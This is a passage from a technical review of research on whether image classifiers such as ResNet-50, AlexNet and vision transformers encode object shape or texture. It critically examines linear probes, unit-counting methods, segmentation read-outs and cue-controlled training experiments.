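Saha and colleagues measured the separation on repainted photographs as the ratio of how often neighbours shared a scene in the content part to how often they did in the style part. A ratio of 1 means no separation. The ratio was 5.3 for Swin-Base, a transformer, and 3.7 for VGG-19. With randomly shuffled labels, the ratio for Swin-Base stayed close to 1, so the separation was not just a result of the map's flexibility.

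ResNets were the exception. For ResNet-50, the ratio was only 1.2, as was the corresponding ratio for style. Saha and colleagues suggest that ResNets encode style in a form that is harder to separate linearly. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the 80.9% accuracy of Hermann and colleagues' texture probe, though artistic style is not the same as a texture class, and the new test used pooled features. The study extends the idea of separable shape and texture to other networks, but it doesn't replicate the result for ResNet-50. The researchers also didn't remove either part from the vision networks to see whether the labels changed.

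### What 716 training images can teach a probe

Before pooling, ResNet-50 has 100,352 activations per image. A probe with 16 outputs has about 1.6 million weights on these activations, and Hermann and colleagues had about 716 training images. With so many more weights than images, a linear classifier can usually fit any set of training labels, including random ones. Even after pooling, the number of activations per image is nearly three times the number of training images.

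This alone doesn't inflate accuracy on held-out images. A probe that had only memorised its training images should do no better than chance on unrelated ones. A probe trained on so few examples might even miss shape information that it would find with more. The problem is that many of the held-out images were related to the training images.

To make the probes generalise, Hermann and colleagues held out one object photograph and one texture photograph for each split. The held-out set contained 483 images on average, or 40.3% of the total.

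These sizes suggest how they built the splits. If they held out one of the ten object photographs and one of the three texture photographs in each class, and trained only on images that used neither, the training set would contain

9/10 × 2/3 = 60%

of the 1,200 images, or 720. The other 480 would be held out, which is very close to the reported figure. Of those 480 images, only 120 would use a held-out object photograph. The other 360 would combine an object photograph from the training set with a held-out texture photograph.

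By this inference, three quarters of the held-out images reuse a shape source from the training set. The probe would have trained on about five versions of each object photograph, each with a different texture, before being tested on another. To succeed, it has to recognise the same photograph under a new texture, which requires some information about its contours or layout but not the ability to recognise cats in general.

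The averages don't show how well the probes did on new objects, which would require separate scores for images with familiar and new object photographs. If ResNet-50's shape probe had been right on 86% of the images with familiar photographs, it could have performed at chance on the rest and still scored 66.2% overall. AlexNet's probe must have done somewhat better than chance on the new photographs, because even with a perfect score on the familiar ones, it would have needed 11.6% on the new ones to reach 77.9% overall. These are extreme cases, and a probe that recognises individual outlines so well would probably recognise some new ones too.

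The texture probes had a harder test. By the same inference, 400 of the 480 held-out images use a new texture photograph, and the probes had only two other photographs of each texture class to learn from. This may partly explain why shape was easier to decode than texture in AlexNet, so the comparison doesn't show that AlexNet encodes shape more strongly.

Hermann and colleagues also report each probe's highest accuracy across 90 passes through its training images. They chose the best pass using the same held-out images on which they report accuracy. This inflates the reported accuracy, because a pass can score highest partly by luck. With 483 images, the effect is probably a few percentage points at most, far too small to explain a score of 66.2% where chance is 6.25%.

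### What counts as shape in the GST images

The shape label is the class of the object photograph, so a probe can predict it using anything that remains of that photograph. Geirhos and colleagues define shape as all the contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form, which include more than its silhouette. A cat's eyes would count as shape, and traces of its original fur might also help the probe.

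Kim and colleagues and Burgert and colleagues both object that the texture cue contains contours. Contours from a photograph of bottles can help a texture probe predict "bottle", so some of its 80.9% accuracy may reflect shape. For a shape probe, these contours belong to the wrong class, so they are more likely to lower its accuracy than to raise it.

A more serious problem is that style transfer makes the images using the activations of an ImageNet-trained network, so the images are not independent of the networks under test, as Hermann and colleagues point out. Style transfer effectively optimises the images to preserve the object's layout in a form that this kind of network encodes. Shape might be harder to decode from images made another way, such as the texture-filled silhouettes used by Baker and colleagues.

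The probe may not have decoded the global outline either. Hermann and colleagues trained a BagNet with 17-pixel windows directly on GST labels, and it learned shape less well than texture. They take this to suggest that classifying shape in these images requires global features. But a window wider than 17 pixels can still cover only an ear or a wheel, so the GST probes do not show whether the networks encode how an object's parts fit together.

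Hermann and colleagues report only chance as a baseline for the probes. A probe on raw pixels would show how much of the accuracy comes from recognising the same object photographs again. A probe on an untrained ResNet-50 would isolate the effect of the architecture. A control with arbitrary labels would show how much a probe of this size can learn by itself. Without these comparisons, the results establish that shape can be decoded above chance, but not that training on ImageNet made it decodable.

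### How the training set decides which cue a classifier follows

The probe was trained on stylised images from the same set as its test images, whereas ResNet-50's final layer was trained on photographs. The final layer therefore faced a domain shift, meaning a difference between training and test images, when it classified GST images. About 39% of the network's labels matched neither the shape nor the texture, even though the scoring considered only 16 classes. Some of the probe's advantage must therefore come from training on the same kind of image it was tested on.

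The training sets also differed in how well texture predicted the correct answer. Texture barely predicted shape labels on GST images, whereas in photographs it usually agrees with the object's category. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, varied this relationship directly. They gave each class its own texture and applied the textures to handwritten digits and small photographs of objects. They then trained linear probes on frozen activations to identify the digit or object, using training images in which the texture matched the correct class with probability p.

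The table gives the results on images whose texture belonged to the wrong class, averaged over several networks.

| Texture matched the class in training | Digits: correct class | Digits: texture's class | Photographs: correct class | Photographs: texture's class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 58.9% | 5.1% | 56.9% | 4.9% |
| 75% | 38.3% | 31.3% | 44.9% | 29.3% |
| 100% | 0.5% | 97.5% | 11.4% | 85.5% |

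Every row uses activations from the same frozen networks. The probes mostly identified the digit or object when texture was uninformative, but almost all of their answers followed texture when it always matched the class. The same activations can therefore support both a successful shape probe and a texture-biased classifier.

The averages include raw pixels in both experiments and two randomly initialised networks in the digit experiment, none of which involve any training. The results are therefore better evidence about linear classifiers than about what ImageNet training encodes. The texture overlays are also artificial, and it isn't clear which row of the table is closest to ImageNet.

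The earlier example with the two numbers s and 5t shows one way in which this can happen. Training often includes a penalty on large weights. Among the many pairs of weights that give the same scores when shape and texture always agree, the penalty favours the pair with the smallest sum of squares. To give a score of +1 for every cat and −1 for every elephant, those weights are 1/26 for the first number and 5/26 for the second. The score is then

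(1/26) × s + (5/26) × 5t = 0.04s + 0.96t

Texture accounts for 96% of the score on ordinary images and determines the classification whenever shape and texture conflict at full strength. The classifier didn't need to learn to ignore shape, because texture differences were larger and it could use them with smaller weights. Real networks also learn the features themselves, so this can only partly explain their texture bias.

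Direct repetitions of the GST probe on newer networks are hard to find, but a study of a different visual task offers a way to separate domain shift from decodability. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) trained linear probes on 25 frozen transformers to predict whether each patch of a photograph belonged to the main object or the background. It then tested the probes, without retraining, on versions of the photographs whose surfaces had been replaced with random textures or colours.

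Most of the probes still worked well, and several lost no accuracy. Probes on most of the transformers trained to classify ImageNet objects became substantially less accurate, but still did better than a guess based on a patch's position alone. On the original photographs, probes on untrained transformers did much worse than those on trained ones.

For the strongest transformers, training new probes directly on the altered images barely improved the results on random textures, so the probes trained on photographs were already using nearly all the linearly available information. Direct training did improve accuracy considerably on artificial images in which the only clue to the object was a feature such as symmetry. Symmetry was therefore decodable, but the original probes had made little use of it.

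The GST experiment has only the equivalent of the directly trained probe. A second probe could be trained on black silhouettes, which contain no texture that could predict the class. Ordinary photographs would be less suitable, because a probe trained on them could learn to identify cats by their fur. If the silhouette probe also identified most of the shapes in GST images, its success could not be due to familiarity with stylised images or with particular object photographs. A low score would be harder to interpret, because silhouettes are unusual images too.

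## Recovering object outlines and counting shape-sensitive units

A shape probe predicts one label per image, such as "cat", and may base it on an ear or the curve of a back. In *Shape or Texture*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) asked how much of an object's outline a network encodes. They define shape as the object's silhouette, the area it covers in the image, whatever the object is. Geirhos and colleagues define shape more broadly, including contours inside the silhouette.

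Islam and colleagues estimated how many of a network's units respond to shape and trained small networks to produce silhouettes from frozen activations. A unit here is one feature of a layer's output, such as one of the 2,048 features of ResNet-50's last stage.

### Comparing pairs of images

The unit count uses photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012, where people have marked the pixels belonging to each object. Islam and colleagues kept the photographs with a single object and repainted each one in the same five textures. A shape pair is two versions of one photograph in different textures, and a texture pair is two photographs of different classes in the same texture.

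The network processes both images of every pair. Let a(i) and b(i) be the activations of unit i for the two images. Their correlation over all the shape pairs is

ρ(i) = Cov(a(i), b(i)) / √(Var(a(i)) × Var(b(i)))

A unit that responds only to shape has nearly the same activation for both images of a shape pair, so its correlation across shape pairs is close to 1. The same calculation over the texture pairs gives a unit's correlation for texture.

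The correlation stands in for mutual information (MI), which measures how much one activation reveals about the other. If a unit's activations follow a normal distribution, then

MI(i) ≥ −½ log(1 − ρ(i)²)

With natural logarithms, a correlation of 0.5 guarantees at least 0.14 units of information, and a correlation of 0.9 guarantees at least 0.83. ResNet-50's activations after each stage are never negative, so they can't follow a normal distribution exactly. Islam and colleagues argue that errors in the estimate should cancel out in comparisons of shape with texture.

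The final step turns the correlations into numbers of units. It comes from Esser, Rombach and Ommer (2020), in *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations*, who divide a layer's units among the factors of interest and a "residual" for everything else. Let r be the average correlation over all N units in the layer. The softmax function then gives shape the following share:

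shape units = N × e^r(shape) / (e^r(shape) + e^r(texture) + e^1)

The residual always has a score of 1, both in the code that Esser and Rombach (2020) released and in the version of the method described in *Connecting metrics for shape-texture knowledge in computer vision* (Oliveira, Marques and Oliveira, 2023). Islam and colleagues describe the scores as sums over the units, not averages. But with 2,048 units, sums would give the residual almost everything, so their figures must come from averages or something close to them.

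| Network | Shape units | Texture units |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | 349 | 692 |
| ResNet-50 trained on SIN | 536 | 477 |
| ResNet-50 trained on both, then on ImageNet | 376 | 640 |
| BagNet, 33-pixel windows | 284 | 825 |
| BagNet, 17-pixel windows | 278 | 839 |
| BagNet, 9-pixel windows | 276 | 841 |

As one would expect, ResNet-50 has about twice as many texture units as shape units after training on ImageNet, but slightly more shape units than texture units after training on SIN.

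The BagNets are a check on the method because they don't have access to a whole silhouette. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built them by replacing many of ResNet-50's 3×3 filters with 1×1 filters, which don't combine neighbouring positions. Each feature in the last layer therefore depends on one small window of the image. A BagNet scores every window for every class and averages the scores, so the arrangement of the windows doesn't affect the result. Even so, the right label was among the top five for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs with 33-pixel windows and 80.5% with 17-pixel windows, about AlexNet's level.

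Brendel and Bethge could identify which windows gave the most evidence for a class. For flamingos, that evidence came from the beak. For the tench, a fish that anglers often hold up in photographs, it often came from fingers against a greenish background. These windows contain short pieces of contour, but not the outline of an animal.

### Why the counts are hard to interpret

The method can assign BagNets about 280 shape units even if they can't encode silhouettes, because softmax gives every factor a share of the units, including a factor that no unit encodes. If the average correlations for shape and texture were both zero, each would get 1 / (1 + 1 + e), or 21% of the units. In a layer of 2,048 units, that is 434, more than the 349 shape units assigned to the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50.

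The original paper has a small example of the same problem. Esser and colleagues applied the method to a classifier of coloured digits, which they describe as insensitive to colour. The method still assigned 11 of the 64 units to colour and 22 to the digit. The formula would assign 11 units to colour if the correlation for colour were zero.

Solving the formula for ResNet-50's 349 and 692 units gives average correlations of about −0.06 for shape and 0.62 for texture. The shape correlation can be negative because the two images in a shape pair never have the same texture, and there are only five textures. If the first image has the texture that excites a unit most, the second must have one of the other four. A unit that responds only to texture therefore has a correlation of −1/4 over the shape pairs.

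One can roughly correct for this by assuming that shape and texture contribute independently to each activation and that the textures are equally common. Shape then accounts for about 10% of the variation in an average unit of the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, compared with about 40% after training on SIN and 1% in the BagNet with 9-pixel windows. These figures could easily be wrong by several percentage points, since the same calculation gives an impossible −5% for ResNet-50's first stage. But they separate the networks much more clearly than the counts do and suggest that ImageNet training leaves some sensitivity to shape in the last stage.

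"Shape" in this experiment covers more than an object's silhouette. The two images in a shape pair come from one photograph, so they share the object's outline, the contours inside it and the layout of the background. A unit that responds to the horizon behind a horse would therefore count towards shape.

Oliveira and colleagues repeated the count on 624 ImageNet-trained networks, including transformers. Shape's share of the units in the penultimate layer ranged only from about 18% to 27%. The balance between shape and texture units correlated at 0.66 with shape bias on the GST set, so each measure explains about 44% of the variation in the other. Networks with more shape units had fewer texture units, roughly one for one. They interpret this as competition between the two kinds of feature, although some of the trade-off must come from the formula, which makes the three shares add up to 100%.

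Kowal, Siam and colleagues (2022), a group that includes several of the same researchers, later avoided this restriction in *A Deeper Dive Into What Deep Spatiotemporal Networks Encode*. They studied video networks and classified each unit separately, using a correlation of 0.5 as the threshold, so a unit could respond to both factors or to neither. Applied to shape and texture, this method would at least identify individual units, whereas the softmax only divides up a total.

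### Drawing masks from frozen activations

Islam and colleagues tested how much of an object's silhouette a network's activations contain. They froze the network and trained a read-out module on its last convolutional activations. The module has one or three convolutional layers with 3×3 filters. It predicts either a mask that marks each pixel as object or background, or a mask that labels each pixel with its class. The training and test images are ordinary photographs from PASCAL VOC.

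The score is the mean intersection over union (mIoU), which is the area where the predicted and correct regions overlap divided by the area covered by either, averaged over categories. For example, if the two regions for a category each cover 100 pixels and share 80, they cover 120 pixels together, so the score for that category is 80 / 120, or 67%.

A useless read-out can still score well above zero on the mask task. Suppose objects cover a quarter of all pixels and a read-out labels everything as background. It scores 75% on background and 0% on objects, for an average of 37.5%. The class-labelled task averages over 20 object classes and the background, so the same read-out scores 75 / 21, or 3.6%.

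The table gives the results for ResNet-50 in percent. "End to end" means Islam and colleagues trained the whole network together with the read-out on the segmentation task.

| | Mask, one layer | Class-labelled, one layer | Mask, three layers | Class-labelled, three layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 48.0 | 6.1 | 58.0 | 6.0 |
| Frozen ImageNet network | 70.6 | 50.9 | 79.8 | 61.6 |
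| Trained end to end | 80.2 | 62.7 | 82.2 | 68.1 |

With three layers, the frozen ImageNet features come within 2.4 points of end-to-end training on masks. They achieve 90% of the gain that end-to-end training makes over the untrained network, even though ImageNet labels don't mark where objects are. The comparison with an untrained network makes this good evidence that ImageNet training made the object's area decodable. The linear probes of Hermann and colleagues lacked this baseline.

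The result also depends on the depth of the read-out. With a single layer, the frozen features achieve only 70% of the possible gain. A three-layer read-out can combine features nonlinearly and use a wider area around each position, so the read-out itself computes part of the outline it produces.

### Where and when the masks become readable

Islam and colleagues also trained one-layer read-outs on each of ResNet-50's five stages. Mask scores rose from 44.7 at the first stage to 52.7, 59.6 and 70.8, then levelled off at 70.6. Scores for class-labelled masks rose at every stage, from 4.6 to 6.4, 10.9, 33.9 and 50.9. The fourth stage therefore separates objects from backgrounds about as well as the fifth, but the objects' classes are much easier to decode from the fifth.

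The paper describes the amount of shape information in the first three stages as surprising. However, the last stage of an untrained network scored 48.0, which is above the first stage's 44.7 and not much below the second stage's 52.7. A fair baseline would be the same stages of an untrained network, which the paper doesn't report. Better evidence for early shape information comes from a read-out with access to all five stages, which scored 77.3 on masks, almost 7 points more than the last stage alone. Early feature maps have a finer grid, which probably helps to place the edge of the mask.

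The unit counts change mostly in the late stages. In the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, the share of shape-sensitive units rose from 12.5% in the first stage to 17.0% in the last, and training on SIN made a noticeable difference only in the last two stages. In AlexNet, the share of shape-sensitive units fell from 21.7% after the convolutional layers to 18.0% in the second fully connected layer, while the share of texture-sensitive units rose from 23.8% to 30.6%. Hermann and colleagues found the same pattern in AlexNet's fully connected layers using linear probes. The two methods have different weaknesses, so their agreement makes the decline more believable.

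To find out when masks become readable, Islam and colleagues trained new read-outs on copies of ResNet-50 saved during its 90 epochs (passes through the training images) of ImageNet training. After 10 epochs, the mask score was 77.1, or 97% of the final 79.4, and the score for class-labelled masks was 52.9, or 88% of the final 60.0. The 97% figure slightly overstates the early progress because an untrained network already has a mask score of about 58. About 89% of the gain above that level came in the first 10 epochs.

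### Finding the silhouette through its texture

A read-out can draw a correct silhouette even if the network encodes only the texture at each position. In an ordinary photograph of a cat on a lawn, it can mark the fur as object and the grass as background. This mask is accurate because the edge of the fur is the cat's outline.

The read-outs' results on differently trained networks are consistent with this. On ordinary photographs, masks from the SIN-trained ResNet-50 scored 76.4, compared with 79.8 for the texture-biased ImageNet network. If the scores depended only on how well a network encodes contours, the order should be the reverse. (The SIN network had not trained on ordinary photographs, which could also explain its lower score.)

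Mütze, Grabowsky and colleagues (2024), in *On the Influence of Shape, Texture and Color for Learning Semantic Segmentation*, confirmed that texture is a useful cue for segmentation. They made training images without object outlines by cutting out patches of each class and filling random polygons with them. They trained some networks only on these images and others only on images with the texture removed, then tested them on ordinary scenes. Neither cue clearly dominated, though the networks trained on shape did better at object borders and on small objects. These networks learned segmentation from scratch, so the results are about the task rather than ImageNet features.

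Fully trained segmentation models also rely on familiar textures. Theodoridis, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Trapped in texture bias?*, tested 68 models that find and outline individual objects. When they repainted whole photographs at full strength, the models kept on average 18% of their original accuracy. When they repainted only the objects, which preserves the contours against the background, the models kept 47%. Preserving the contours evidently helps, but the models still lost more than half their accuracy.

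One counterexample is SAM 2, a segmentation model from a family trained on about a billion masks. In *TextureSAM*, Cohen, Meivar and colleagues (2025) found that it tends to break up regions that a person would see as one texture, which they attribute to a bias towards object shape. A model can learn to favour outlines if it trains on enough of them, but ImageNet networks are trained without any.

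### Masks on stylised images

Islam and colleagues applied the read-outs to stylised versions of the PASCAL VOC test photographs, which makes the texture shortcut much harder to use. Stylising gives the background the same texture as the object, so a read-out can no longer separate them by a difference in texture, such as fur against grass.

| ResNet-50's training | Mask | Class-labelled mask |
|---|---|---|
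| ImageNet | 45.7 | 8.5 |
| SIN | 60.3 | 26.4 |
| Both, then ImageNet | 44.5 | 9.0 |

The ImageNet network, which had the best masks on ordinary photographs, is now almost 15 points behind the SIN network. Its score of 45.7 is not far above the 37.5 that a read-out in the earlier example would get by labelling everything as background. Training on both datasets and then on ImageNet alone gives no advantage over training only on ImageNet, so the last phase either removed whatever the SIN images had added or left it in a form these read-outs could not use.

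The paper doesn't give the depth of the read-outs that scored 45.7 in the stylised test. That score is 34 points below the 79.8 for a three-layer read-out but only 25 points below the 70.6 for a one-layer read-out, so the 34-point difference may not all be due to texture.

The images also differ in more than texture. Theodoridis and colleagues found that strong stylisation sometimes erases the edges of objects completely, leaving no outline to encode. Style transfer damages images even without adding a new texture. When the researchers ran photographs through it with the style strength set to zero, the models' accuracy fell to 58% of its original level.

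The read-outs were probably affected by a domain shift too, since Islam and colleagues apparently trained them on ordinary photographs and did not retrain them for the stylised test. They could have failed even if the outline was available in features they had not learned to use. The comparison between networks is fairer because both were tested on the same images, although the SIN network had already been trained on repainted pictures like these.

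The evidence therefore supports only a limited version of the claim that ImageNet networks encode shape. On ordinary photographs, a read-out can recover the area an object covers far better from these networks than from an untrained one. There is no good evidence that the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 encodes the silhouette independently of texture, although the stylised test can't rule it out. The linear probes that recovered the shape class from stylised images don't settle the question, because they were trained on such images and may have needed only part of an outline. Training the read-outs on stylised photographs, with an untrained network as a baseline, would show whether the network also encodes the whole silhouette.

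The gap between the two scores in each row is a poor measure of anything about the network, though Islam and colleagues treat it as an approximate measure of shape information that the network does not connect with a class. The gap is 37 points for the ImageNet network and 34 for the SIN network. It is also 34 points for the read-out that labels everything as background, because one task averages over two categories and the other over 21.

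*Shape or Texture* concludes in its accompanying slides that shape-biased models do not encode global object shape. One example is a stylised bird that the SIN network classifies correctly, although the read-out recovers only part of its silhouette. This is a good reason to doubt that the network needs the whole outline to recognise a bird. It is weaker evidence about what the network encodes, because the read-out may have failed to recover shape information that the network does encode.

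### Removing "shape units"

To find out which units matter, Islam and colleagues also ranked the units by their mutual information over the shape pairs and over the texture pairs, then trained new read-outs on only the highest-ranked units from each ranking. The top texture units gave better masks than the top shape units in the ImageNet network, but the reverse was true in the SIN network.

A second experiment kept the existing read-outs and set the activations of selected units to zero. The table gives the scores on ordinary photographs with 300 units of each kind set to zero.

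| Units removed | ImageNet network: mask | ImageNet network: class-labelled | SIN network: mask | SIN network: class-labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.6 | 50.9 | 76.4 | 53.7 |
| Shape | 61.6 | 38.0 | 58.6 | 25.8 |
| Texture | 66.3 | 37.6 | 55.0 | 27.9 |
| Residual | 62.9 | 40.0 | 62.3 | 30.1 |

Islam and colleagues conclude that the SIN network relies more on its shape units than the ImageNet network does, because removing them lowers its scores more. However, the starting scores match those of a one-layer read-out for the ImageNet network and a three-layer read-out for the SIN network, and a deeper read-out may be more fragile when units are removed. The SIN network's scores also fall steeply when it loses texture or residual units. Its mask score is lower without 300 texture units than without 300 shape units, but with 200 units removed, it is higher without texture units (62.5)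 than without shape units (57.3).

Even a clean result would apply to the read-out rather than the network's own classifier. Islam and colleagues feed the altered activations into a module they trained to draw masks, and they don't report whether any of the network's ImageNet labels changed. The read-out can also use the position of each activation, which pooling removes before the final layer. A silhouette depends on position, so a unit could be essential for drawing a cat's outline but have almost no weight in the score for "cat".

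Passing the same altered activations through the pooling step and the final layer would have tested the classifier itself with little extra work. Zeroing whole units would still be imprecise, because a unit that responds to shape usually responds to texture as well, and zeroing it removes both responses.

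## Training experiments that control which cue predicts the label

Nobody knows how well shape alone or texture alone would predict ImageNet's labels. A network may classify by texture because texture is the better predictor in those photographs, or because texture is easier for convolutional networks to learn. Researchers can distinguish between these explanations by building images in which they control whether shape or texture predicts the label.

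### When only shape predicts the label

Hermann and colleagues trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 from scratch on images whose shape and texture came from different classes, once with the shape class as the label and once with the texture class. Both networks learned to classify Geirhos Style-Transfer (GST) images by shape. The comparison with texture is less clear, because style transfer may not preserve the texture class well. When Geirhos and colleagues asked people to go by texture, the participants chose the texture class for only 14.2% of the images, compared with 6.25% expected by chance.

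Navon figures allow a fairer comparison of shape and texture because the two cues differ only in scale. Each figure is a large letter built from small copies of another letter, such as an H made of Ts. The large letter counts as the shape and the small one as the texture. Both networks learned the large letters at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet needed fewer images and less training to learn the large letters.

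A convolutional network can therefore easily learn shape when only shape predicts the label. On ImageNet, however, shape and texture both predict the label to some extent, and these experiments don't test which one a network learns when it could use either.

### Making texture less reliable

Hermann and colleagues also changed how reliable texture was as a cue on ImageNet by using augmentation, or random changes to the training images. Colour distortion, blur and noise damage surface detail more than outlines. Standard training uses random crops as small as 8% of a photograph's area, which may leave a patch of fur and no outline. Raising the minimum to 64% keeps more of the object in view.

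The table shows the results for ResNet-50 as the researchers added these changes one after another. The last column gives accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, a collection of drawings of the same 1,000 categories.

| Training | Shape bias | Shape match | Texture match | ImageNet accuracy | Sketch accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| + colour distortion | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
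| + blur | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 76.8% | 29.0% |
| + noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| + larger crops | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| + changes to more images | 55.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% | 30.4% |
| + three times the training | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

Shape match more than tripled, so the network didn't just get worse at recognising texture. If texture match had fallen to 23.3% while shape match stayed at 11.7%, shape bias would have reached only 33%.

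The sketch results are less impressive. Most of the gain in sketch accuracy came from colour distortion, which may simply have made the network less dependent on colour. Sketch accuracy stopped improving after the larger crops were introduced, while shape bias rose by another 13.5 points. The last steps seem to have done less to improve shape recognition than to change which cue the network follows when shape and texture conflict.

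ImageNet's labels could also encourage texture bias, since many dog breeds have similar outlines but different coats. To test this, Hermann and colleagues trained networks on tasks that need no labels, such as predicting how far an image has been rotated. They then froze the convolutional layers and trained the remaining layers on ImageNet's labels. The rotation task raised AlexNet's shape bias from 29.8% to 47.0% and ResNet-50's from 21.9% to 32.3%, but every network in the comparison remained texture-biased. The labels may still have contributed to that bias, because the retrained layers learned from them.

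### What an untrained network already encodes

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) set the reliability of a cue to a known value using a set of artificial images called Trifeature. Each image shows one of ten shapes, with one of ten textures and one of ten colours. The shape fits inside a 128×128-pixel square placed at random in a 224×224-pixel image, and a 10×10-pixel patch is enough to identify the texture. Hermann and Lampinen could make one feature predict the label while the other two gave no information about it. They also used Navon figures.

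They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on these images and then used linear probes to decode every feature, including those unrelated to the label. For comparison, they ran the same probes on untrained networks.

Probes on the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet identified both the large and the small letter of Navon figures with more than 60% accuracy, where chance is 4.3%. Probes on an untrained ResNet-50 reached about 25%. On Trifeature images, colour was the easiest feature to decode from the untrained networks, followed by shape and then texture.

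Random filters give different values for different patterns, even though they don't detect letters. A probe trained on thousands of these values can often find a weighting that separates the letters, so it learns to tell them apart using only the network's random measurements.

Chance is therefore a poor baseline for claims that a network has *learned* to encode shape. If a probe on a trained AlexNet identified 65% of the large letters, its accuracy would be 15 times chance but hardly better than that of a probe on an untrained AlexNet. Hermann and colleagues had no untrained baseline for their GST probes, so ImageNet training could even have made shape harder to decode.

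The untrained baseline also weakens Hermann and Lampinen's inference that AlexNet's fully connected layers remove shape information. In the untrained AlexNet, decoding accuracy fell through the same layers for every feature, so some of the decline may come from the architecture. Training must still have had an effect, because in the ImageNet-trained network texture became easier to decode through those layers. The researchers also narrowed the layers to suit their small number of classes, using 95 units for Navon figures instead of the usual 4,096, which probably made the decline steeper.

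### Enhancement and suppression

Training made the feature that predicted the label easier to decode than in the untrained network, unless decoding accuracy was already 100%. Hermann and Lampinen call this enhancement. The other features became harder to decode, which they call suppression, but decoding accuracy stayed above chance.

A probe can still recover shape from a network trained to classify texture, but less well than before training. The shape information seems to be left over from the network's random initialization. A successful probe for an unused feature therefore does not necessarily mean that the network learned the feature and then failed to use it.

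In ImageNet, unlike in this experiment, both cues help to predict the label. Hermann and Lampinen therefore repeated the experiment with pairs of features that each predicted the label perfectly. After training, one feature in each pair was always much easier to decode than the other. Colour was easier to decode than shape, and shape was easier than texture, which was also the order before training. The less decodable feature sometimes became harder to decode than it had been in the untrained network. When AlexNet could use either colour or shape, for example, this happened to shape in the last convolutional layer.

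The experiments also varied how often a second feature agreed with the one that determined the label. Suppression of the second feature stayed about the same as agreement increased, until the two features agreed 90% of the time, when the second was slightly enhanced. Training can therefore fail to make a fairly good predictor more decodable if a perfect one is available.

### An easy feature against a better one

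In another experiment, Hermann and Lampinen paired a difficult feature that predicted the label well with an easier feature that predicted it less well. In the experiments described so far, the more predictive feature was never the harder one to decode. Each input was a list of 32 binary digits. A weighted sum of the digits could compute the easy feature. The difficult feature was the exclusive or (XOR) of two digits, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. No weighted sum can compute XOR, so a network has to compute it in intermediate steps.

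A small fully connected network relied more on the easy feature than on the difficult one, even when the easy feature matched the label 80% of the time and the difficult one 90%. The researchers measured reliance on each feature by making the other uninformative in the test set and checking how often the network's answers followed the feature being measured.

In this experiment, probes could reliably decode XOR only from networks that used it. Nonlinear probes trained on four times as many examples did little better. A probe could still identify a single input about 80% of the time, even when that input had no bearing on the label. If errors on the two inputs were independent, combining the two predictions would give the correct XOR only about 68% of the time.

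XOR probably differs from shape because it can't be decoded before training. A feature that random filters already expose can remain decodable in a network that doesn't use it, while one that takes several learned steps to compute may never form. Random filters probably expose local contours. The arrangement of an object's parts depends on combinations of features, so it may be closer to XOR, though these experiments didn't test that.

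Later work supports the idea that an easy feature hinders the learning of a difficult one. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that when an easy feature competes with XOR in a two-layer network, the easy feature inevitably dominates if its correlation with the label is as strong as possible. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports an intervention that, after each round of training, barred the next round from using the directions that had become most prominent in the weights. The network then learned more complex features that ordinary training had missed, so it already had the capacity to learn them.

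### Ignored features that remain decodable

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, were more optimistic about ignored features. Their "Dominoes" images have a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and something harder to classify in the bottom half. Depending on the version, the bottom half is a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a photograph of a car or a truck. The bottom half determines the label, but the top half agrees with the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of training images.

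The test set has four groups, one for each combination of top and bottom, and worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among them. A network that classifies images by the top digit gets every mismatched image wrong, so its worst-group accuracy is 0%. ResNet-20, a small convolutional network, scored 0% when the top digit agreed with the label in every training image.

Kirichenko and colleagues then trained a linear classifier on the frozen features, using images whose top and bottom halves were unrelated. For the 7s and 9s, worst-group accuracy rose from 0% to about 99%. It was also high for the coats and dresses, but much lower for the cars and trucks.

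An appendix to the paper gives a good baseline for these results. The researchers trained a network on only the 0s and 1s, so it had never seen the harder images, and fitted a linear classifier to its features in the same way. This classifier scored 92.5% on 7s and 9s, 92.1% on clothes and 61.4% on vehicles, where guessing gives 50%. Convolutional filters slide across the whole image, so filters that detect the strokes of a 0 or a 1 will also give useful values for a 7 or a sleeve.

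For clothes and vehicles, the network that had trained on complete images with perfect agreement did about as well as this baseline, so there is no sign that it had learned anything about the coats or the cars. But for the 7s and 9s, the increase from 92% to 99% suggests that the network learned something about the digits, even though it always got their labels wrong in a conflict. This is a clearer example than the probes on ImageNet networks provide of a network learning about one cue but classifying by another, although it comes from an easy task with two classes.

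Decoding beat the baseline on all three versions when the top digit agreed with the label only 95% or 99% of the time. These networks also classified many images correctly when the top half was black, so they had learned the harder feature and probably used it to some extent. The test isn't perfect, because a black square has few white pixels and may look more like a 1 than a 0. Shape and texture don't agree perfectly on ImageNet either, so these conditions probably match it better than 100% agreement does.

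A related test in the same paper made shape the ignored feature. The researchers coloured handwritten digits so that colour predicted the class, and a small convolutional network learned to follow the colour. Even when worst-group accuracy was 0%, a linear classifier could identify the digits from the network's features almost as well as a network trained without the colour cue. But Alain and Bengio found that digits are easy to decode from random filters, so high accuracy here is weak evidence that the network learned their shapes.

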